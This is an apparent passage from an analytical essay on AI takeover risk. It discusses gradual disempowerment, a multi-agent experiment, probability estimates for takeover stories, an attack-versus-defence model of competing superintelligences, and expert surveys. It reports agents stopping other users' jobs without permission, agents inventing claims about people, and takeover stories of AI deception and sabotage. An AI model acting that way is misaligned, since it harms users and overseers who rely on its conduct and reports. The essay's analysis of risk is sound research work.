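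Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. People earn money by producing things, and their spending influences what gets produced. AI could break this connection. Companies would replace workers to keep up with competitors, and workers would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to acquire. People might still be rich, but an increasing share of the economy would serve AI operations. In a worse case, people might be unable to afford land or energy because AI companies could use these resources more profitably.

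States similarly depend on people. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial example of what happens when this dependence weakens, since their rulers have less need to listen to citizens. Any government might be in that position if AI ran the economy, the police and the army. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI to advise them, write the laws and carry them out.

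Culture has depended on people too. Customs and ideologies can harm their followers, but one that destroys its whole community usually disappears with it. If AI systems create ideas and pass them to each other, an idea could spread without healthy people, or without any people. A small early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

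Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to worsen losses in others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to support everyone. People would still have incomes, but they would depend on the government for them, and the government would no longer need their taxes. The support would last only as long as the people running the government still cared about citizens. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions will not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

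Gradual failure might begin before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams are more productive but let the AI shape their values, important work could drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it.

### Everyone, or only most people?

In an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, Wiblin raised the objection that if people own all the AI, its profits go to people. Duvenaud argued that competition creates a race to the bottom even if everybody has a perfectly aligned AI.

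Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed criticism. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. Even if wages disappear, some people will own shares, and obedient AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages, or competition between the systems may push wages down to the cost of the computers they run on. People with money will still decide which culture sells.

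Davidson also could not see how Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power against their will, since there are only a few dozen of them and truthful AI could tell them what was coming. Davidson guessed that a scenario in which *all* humans lose power despite having solved technical alignment was about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

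Kulveit replied that ownership and political office may not bring real control. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so people who live on investments need the state to remain on their side. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Culture also shapes what people want to buy. Kulveit pointed to anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter and even Elon Musk.

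Kulveit also expects institutions to align AI with themselves rather than with the individuals who nominally lead them. If the US government's AI serves the state as a whole, officials could end up approving decisions they no longer really make. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. As with the earlier point about share prices, an AI can faithfully serve an organisation without serving the people the organisation is supposed to benefit.

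But Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter thought the example of the king counted against Kulveit, because English kings didn't lose power smoothly and unnoticed. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully with those examples in mind. An AI version of this history would look more like an ordinary takeover story.

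A defender of the paper tried a simpler model, in which two teams of people and AI compete for a week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but requires that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive but its people would lose control of the team.

One critic changed the model to show where the danger came from. Suppose Team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If people have solved alignment, B's AI can compete as hard as A's and let people decide later what to do with the gains. B then wins almost half the time. If they haven't, B might delay for a month to do safety work that has a 50% chance of success. It then needs a head start of more than a month, so its chance of winning with aligned AI is

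2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Caution cut B's chances by about two-thirds, but only because alignment was unsolved. The critic saw this as a danger of misaligned AI, made worse by competition, rather than as gradual disempowerment. The critic also estimated that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of world output, a share that would shrink as AI made the economy grow. Others objected that people want much more than food, and that a country that spent nothing on its people could still outgrow one that supported them.

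They disagreed most about whether safety would set a company back once or every year. The defender expected that proving an AI trustworthy would always take a lot of resources, even if the AI was aligned, so people who skipped the proof would keep winning. A company that gives up 10% of its resources once still has 90% of what it would otherwise have, while one that falls 10% further behind every year has about 12% after 20 years. Neither side had evidence about which was more likely.

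Davidson also wondered whether AI could stay misaligned by just the amount that gradual disempowerment requires. Badly misaligned AI would seek power, as in Cotra's scenario, while well-aligned AI would help people improve its successors. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive between these extremes, where millions of AI systems fail to finish that work over many years. Davidson could imagine this happening and found it more convincing than expected. People might come to prefer AI that flattered them and played down the danger. They might also decide that AI deserved to pursue its own aims, while those who objected used less AI and lost influence.

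A small group with obedient AI could still do terrible things, and it might accept human extinction, as Critch fears some people will. But if the group remains in control, the result is not an AI takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also sets a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that many people could lose influence, but a less convincing one that everyone would or that nobody could reverse it.

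### Can people respond in time?

Davidson hoped that a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It models how people lose skills when they rely on AI. In the model, people stay independent until AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale, and then their skills collapse quite suddenly and recover extremely slowly. One of the findings behind the model is that endoscopists who had used AI for 12 weeks detected 21% fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without it.

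People can have power without skill, since a rich person can hire an expert. But a board that has forgotten how to run its company can't do much with a check-in, even if it finds time for one. In the model, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human ability, and occasional AI failures help because they force people to practise. This suggests an easy remedy, although a company that was the only one to adopt the 20% rule would work more slowly than its competitors. The sudden collapse comes from the model's equations, and one study of endoscopists isn't enough to establish that whole societies behave the same way.

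*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. A long interruption, perhaps from a war or a chip shortage, could give people a chance to recover some influence. It would probably have to last much longer than OpenAI's eleven-day pause in 2026. Gradual disempowerment might be hard to notice because it is slow, but a slower scenario also leaves more time for something to interrupt it.

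### Separate agents with a shared budget

Experiments can test a much smaller claim, that AI agents serving different people may produce a bad result for the group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent acting for everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, spread over four settings. In each setting the users had to share something that was too scarce to satisfy them all:

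- In the research setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs. The score was the value of the work completed, as a percentage of the best possible.
- In the software setting, four programmers needed limited testing machines before a release deadline. The score was the value of the changes that made it into the release, again compared with the best possible.
- In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar. An agent succeeded if it booked its patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient it displaced.
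- In the personal assistant setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and the researchers checked whether the result honoured one user's particular request.

| Setting | One agent for everyone (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents that could communicate (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
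| Personal assistant | About twice the teams' success rate | |

The separate agents did worse in every setting, even though each request was within the models' abilities. Loyalty to different users was only part of the reason. In the research setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the personal assistant setting, somebody nearly always sent the important request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had often paid before receiving it. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, relying on the calendar and shared patient notes.

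These are mostly failures of coordination, similar to the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams with a common goal. Many of these agents barely took part, whereas Critch's boards hand over control because they are trying too hard to win. The agents also weren't perfectly honest, as Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, found invented claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' personal assistant episodes.

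One result looks more like ruthless competition. In the research setting, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 rarely did this and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually had higher total scores than episodes of the same scenario without it, so an organisation that looked only at total output might choose agents that interfere with other users' jobs.

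But the simulations leave out the process that most concerns Critch and Kulveit and colleagues. Successful agents don't gain money or power for the next round, unsuccessful ones don't go bankrupt, and no user gives up control to keep up with a rival. A team that achieves 30% of the best result loses an evening's computing budget but is no worse off the next day. An experiment that tested the concern more directly would run for many rounds, let winners expand, and measure whether users gradually stopped supervising their agents.

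The remedies worked well, which gives some support to Kosoy's view that cooperation is a solvable problem. Clearer instructions raised success in the clinic to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the single agent's results. In the research setting, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent once they had a leader told to put the most valuable work first. For group orders, a rule that blocked payment until an agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed episodes into successes, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

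However, someone with authority over the shared system had to impose each remedy. A clinic can give all its agents the same instructions, but competing companies and countries have no common manager. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that people can't count on having a leader in systems that arise on their own. Putting one AI in charge of everyone's requests would avoid much of the coordination problem. Across a whole economy, though, it would give that AI the kind of position Alex has to seize.

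## What the omissions do to a probability estimate

Cotra argues that AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race forward, her training method is enough and safety efforts stay naive. This is a conditional probability, the chance of takeover given that those assumptions hold. A forecast needs the overall probability, which also covers worlds where they fail. Cotra distinguishes the two, but a reader of her long and convincing story of disaster at Magma may conclude that takeover is more likely than not overall. Added details tend to make a story more believable, even though they lower the probability that events happen exactly as described.

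### From one story to a forecast

With invented numbers, suppose a story's premises have a 20% chance of holding, and takeover then has a 60% chance. The overall probability also depends on the risk in every other world. If that is 5%, the total is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

and if it is 50%, the total is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52

Two people could agree about everything in the story and still put the probability of AI takeover at 16% and 52%. They would also disagree about how much the story matters. If both decided that its premises were twice as likely as they had thought, the lower forecast would rise from 16% to 27%, but the higher one would rise only from 52% to 54%, because the second person already thought takeover was nearly as likely if the premises were false.

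Critics of single-developer stories would change different parts of this sum. Pluralists think rivals might stop a misaligned AI, so they would lower the 60%. Structural critics think competition is dangerous even where the story's premises fail, so they would raise the 5%.

Rivalry can also change the 20%. If a story has three independent premises, each with a 60% chance, all three hold about 22% of the time. But Cotra's premises are probably not independent, because a race favours the least cautious developers. If the premise of naive safety efforts has a 90% chance once companies are racing, the figure rises to about 32%, so rivals can make the story about 50% more likely even if its plot leaves them out.

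The total probability also depends on which outcomes it includes. A war between people using obedient AI could be a catastrophe without being an AI takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues for keeping such pathways separate when estimating probabilities, because avoiding the overall disaster means avoiding all of them. A safeguard against one pathway may not protect against another.

### Five developers instead of one

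Adding developers can push the risk either way. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a system that takes over. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

If the five developers' failures are perfectly correlated, so that all of them fail or none does, the probability that at least one fails is still 10%. If the failures are independent, each developer would need to cut its risk to about 2% to bring that probability down to 10%.

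Developers' failures are probably partly correlated, because companies use similar training methods but make different mistakes. For example, there might be a 25% chance that alignment is hard, with each of five developers having a 34% chance of failing if it is hard and a 2% chance if it is easy. A single developer's risk is still 10% on average, but the chance that at least one of the five fails is about 29%.

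Rivals that can stop a takeover lower all these figures. If they halve each developer's chance of releasing a system that succeeds, the independent case falls from 41% to 23%, and the perfectly correlated case from 10% to 5%. Halving the risk is less plausible in the correlated case, because if one developer's AI is misaligned, so are all its rivals' AIs, and people would be relying on misaligned systems to block one another.

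The 10% would also probably change as companies enter the market. A lone developer with plenty of time might reduce its risk to 3%, while five developers in a hurry might each have a risk of 10% or more. But a lone developer has nobody to learn from and nobody to stop its AI if it fails.

### A race between attack and defence

Whether rivals can stop a takeover depends on timing as well as on how many rivals there are. *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, examines whether one superintelligent AI would end up in control or several would share power. It assumes that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI already exists.

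In their basic model, the leading AI attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the rival sets up a defence as soon as it can. The outcome depends on three lengths of time:

- Lag time is how long after the leading AI the second one begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the second AI needs to plan and set up a defence.

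The leader wins, and the outcome is unipolar, if

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the leading AI needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and a rival 51 days behind it needs 50 days to prepare a defence. The leader strikes on day 100, one day before the defence is ready. If a shortage of computing power makes both tasks take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack isn't ready until day 150, while the defence is ready on day 126. Limiting resources can therefore help the AI that is behind.

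The speed of takeoff cancels out of the formula because both AIs are assumed to need the same amount of time for it. This differs from Kokotajlo's view that a short lead becomes more dangerous when progress is fast. He was concerned with how much stronger the leader would be, whereas in this model a finished defence always works, however strong the attacker. Fast progress could still matter indirectly, by making attacks quicker to prepare.

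The formula also helps to compare the takeover stories. Suppose a rival is two months behind and needs one month to defend itself. Gwern's Clippy gets from its first night to a nuclear attack in about a month, so it would win easily. Sable starts sabotaging its competitors only after about five months, when this rival's defence would have been ready for two months. A close race between companies, like the one in 2026, rules out a single winner only if the gap between them is short compared with the time an attack takes.

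Since nobody knows these times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use probabilities instead. In one example, someone expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the possible orders:

| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
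| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The leader wins with a probability of at least 92%. In another example, the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3, and the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.3%. The model shows what someone's beliefs imply, but it doesn't supply those beliefs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that attacks are faster than defences, based partly on cybersecurity. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will work. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws is in a much better position.

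The basic model has only two AIs, which know who is ahead and never bargain. In later versions, an AI weighs whether attacking is worthwhile. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if its chance of winning is above 60%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, it will attack only if that chance is above 80%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a single winner becomes less likely as the number of AIs grows, especially if none of them knows who is ahead. An attacker that has an independent 80% chance of beating each of four rivals has only a 41% chance of beating them all. Having more rivals also means facing more potential attackers, which makes defence more attractive.

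They tentatively think humanity would be safer with several superintelligences. In their thought experiment, each new one has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single AI wins, it has a 10% chance of being on humanity's side. If there are many, about 10% will be, and those can speak up for people. But this assumes the chances are independent. If every developer uses the same flawed method, there might be a 10% chance that all the AIs are aligned and a 90% chance that none is. Even if about 10% were sure to be aligned, they might not be enough to protect people, who could also die in a war between the others.

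The draft also doesn't recommend adding developers. More of them would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI, or to find and disable it in time. Extra developers could therefore raise the overall probability of disaster even if they lowered the probability conditional on such an AI existing. For example, if they cut the conditional probability from 60% to 40% but raised the chance that such an AI exists from 30% to 50%, the overall probability would rise from 18% to 20%.

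The assumption that AIs never bargain probably makes a single winner look too likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that AIs might hide their strength and have no way to commit to a deal, but they allow that large gains from trade could keep the peace. They also think the model fits a conflict between AI and people poorly, because that would be more like a conventional war. The model estimates how many AIs would be left in control, so it can inform only part of a takeover forecast.

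### What researchers estimated

The best attempt to divide the risk between different stories is now quite old. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

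- "Superintelligence": the brain-in-a-box story, in which a single AI quickly takes over.
- Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*: the story of influence-seeking AIs.
- Part I of the same work: the story of AIs with easily measured goals.
- War: developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Misuse: somebody causes the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, outside such a war.

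The median estimate for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, except for "Other scenarios", which had the highest median at 20%. Most of the other scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. The median respondent gave the three scenarios involving misaligned AI a combined 50%, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for a single AI seizing power since entering the field. So even before Cotra wrote her story, specialists as a group didn't treat that scenario as the main danger.

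Respondents disagreed widely, although the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, giving a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Carlier and colleagues warn that the scenarios could overlap and that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". Their definition of an AI catastrophe even included a nuclear war that aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time.

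Respondents gave these shares on the assumption that a catastrophe had occurred, and the survey's summary did not give the overall risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which drew on the unpublished full results, put the median estimate of that risk at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 10% share to "Superintelligence" would put the overall chance of that scenario at 1%.

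Soon after Karnofsky published his 2022 nearcast about aligning Magma's AI, two forecasters estimated the company's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. One said 25%, with a range of 10% to 50% for where that view might end up after a few months of full-time thought. The other said 56%, with a range of 42% to 78%.

The two forecasters reached these numbers in different ways. The more pessimistic one added up four routes to success, giving 10% to some unforeseen theoretical insight and 5% to each of three known approaches. The other started with a 10% to 60% chance that AI would follow its developers' intentions without months of extra work. If the AI didn't, this forecaster gave Magma an even chance of getting help from advanced AI assistants, a 50% to 90% chance of fixing the problem with that help, and a 10% chance of fixing it without.

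Both estimates assume that Magma is careful and leads its rivals by six months to two years. The forecasters wondered whether such a lead was realistic. With more than two years, companies might be able to cooperate, and with less than six months, they might compete and spy on each other, so a lead in between could be unlikely. The leading companies of 2026 seemed much closer together than the estimates assume, so a forecaster can't take either estimate as the chance that a real company would succeed. The pessimist said the chances might be much worse outside Karnofsky's assumptions.

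### Newer surveys

Many later estimates combine every kind of disaster into one number, often called p(doom). In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In February 2026, 59 people working on existential risk answered a similar question about the period up to 2100, and their median estimate was 25%. Most of them wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, and they leaned slightly towards wanting less work on misaligned AI, but they were not asked how likely each danger was.

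Individual forecasts have the same problem. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. That estimate covers failures by people, organisations and states as well as by AI models. They list the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 10% to 20%. Hinton calls any such number a "wild guess". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that scenarios with the same total probability can have very different consequences. They can also call for different remedies.

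*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent to the 2021 survey. It asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They put it at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers to release unsafe systems.

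These numbers are chances of a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so they are not chances of AI takeover. Catastrophes from competition and from dangerous capabilities can overlap, since a race could cause the release of a dangerous system. The probability of at least one of them is between 21.5%, if every catastrophe from competition also involved dangerous capabilities, and 38.1%, if the two never coincided.

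The experts also estimated the risks if people took practical steps to reduce them. They still gave dangerous capabilities more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but no longer gave competitive dynamics a chance that high. So they took competition seriously but didn't see it as unstoppable, which is a more hopeful view than Critch's Production Web. However, they were considering the next five years, while Critch's argument is largely about what happens once AI can run whole industries.

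### Several futures instead of one

A forecaster can also write several stories that branch at the most important uncertainties. *The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), does this with five scenarios that vary how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several competitors develop it. Each scenario has two endings and a list of assumptions.

In the "Plateau" scenario, progress has stalled by late 2026, and the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one enormous training run. In one ending, the results are disappointing, investors leave and AI becomes a cheap, useful tool. In the other, the run succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and four months later a competitor releases an equally good model that anyone can download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks, and governments ban the open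 release of large models. Neither ending is an AI takeover, but rivals and governments change the course of events, which they never do in Cotra's story.

CFG wants policymakers to test their plans against all these futures, so a forecaster still has to decide how likely each one is. Using CFG's two variables and invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Future | Probability | Chance of AI takeover | Contribution to the total |
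| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress, one developer | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Fast progress, several developers | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Gradual progress, one developer | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Gradual progress, several developers | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 23.5% |

A single-developer story with a fast takeoff covers only the top row. The table also shows where critics disagree. A pluralist who thinks rivals would halve the danger in the second row gets a total of 18.5%, while a structural critic who raises the chance in the fourth row to 40% gets a total of 37%.

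Forecasters can also change the probabilities as evidence comes in. "Plateau" looks less likely than it did in 2025, because OpenAI's agents got much better at research tasks during 2026. With only a single story, forecasters have no guidance about which future to consider instead when its assumptions fail.

But a piece that covers many scenarios has less room to argue for each one. Cotra spends most of a long essay on why training might teach Alex to deceive people and why the obvious remedies might not work, so a reader who disagrees can find the step that seems wrong. In "Plateau", a research group gets past a powerful model's safeguards in a couple of sentences, with no explanation of how. Ten short endings may show that the future is uncertain without giving readers much reason to choose between them.

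The number of branches also doubles with each yes-or-no question, so five questions give 32 possible futures. One researcher who commented on the survey by Carlier and colleagues was mapping combinations of AI scenarios and expected tens of millions unless experts first ranked the options by likelihood. Nobody could write all those stories, so a forecaster might do better to keep a rough table of the main branches and write a story as detailed as Cotra's only for those that contribute most to the total. With the invented numbers above, the first story would be the one with fast progress and several developers.
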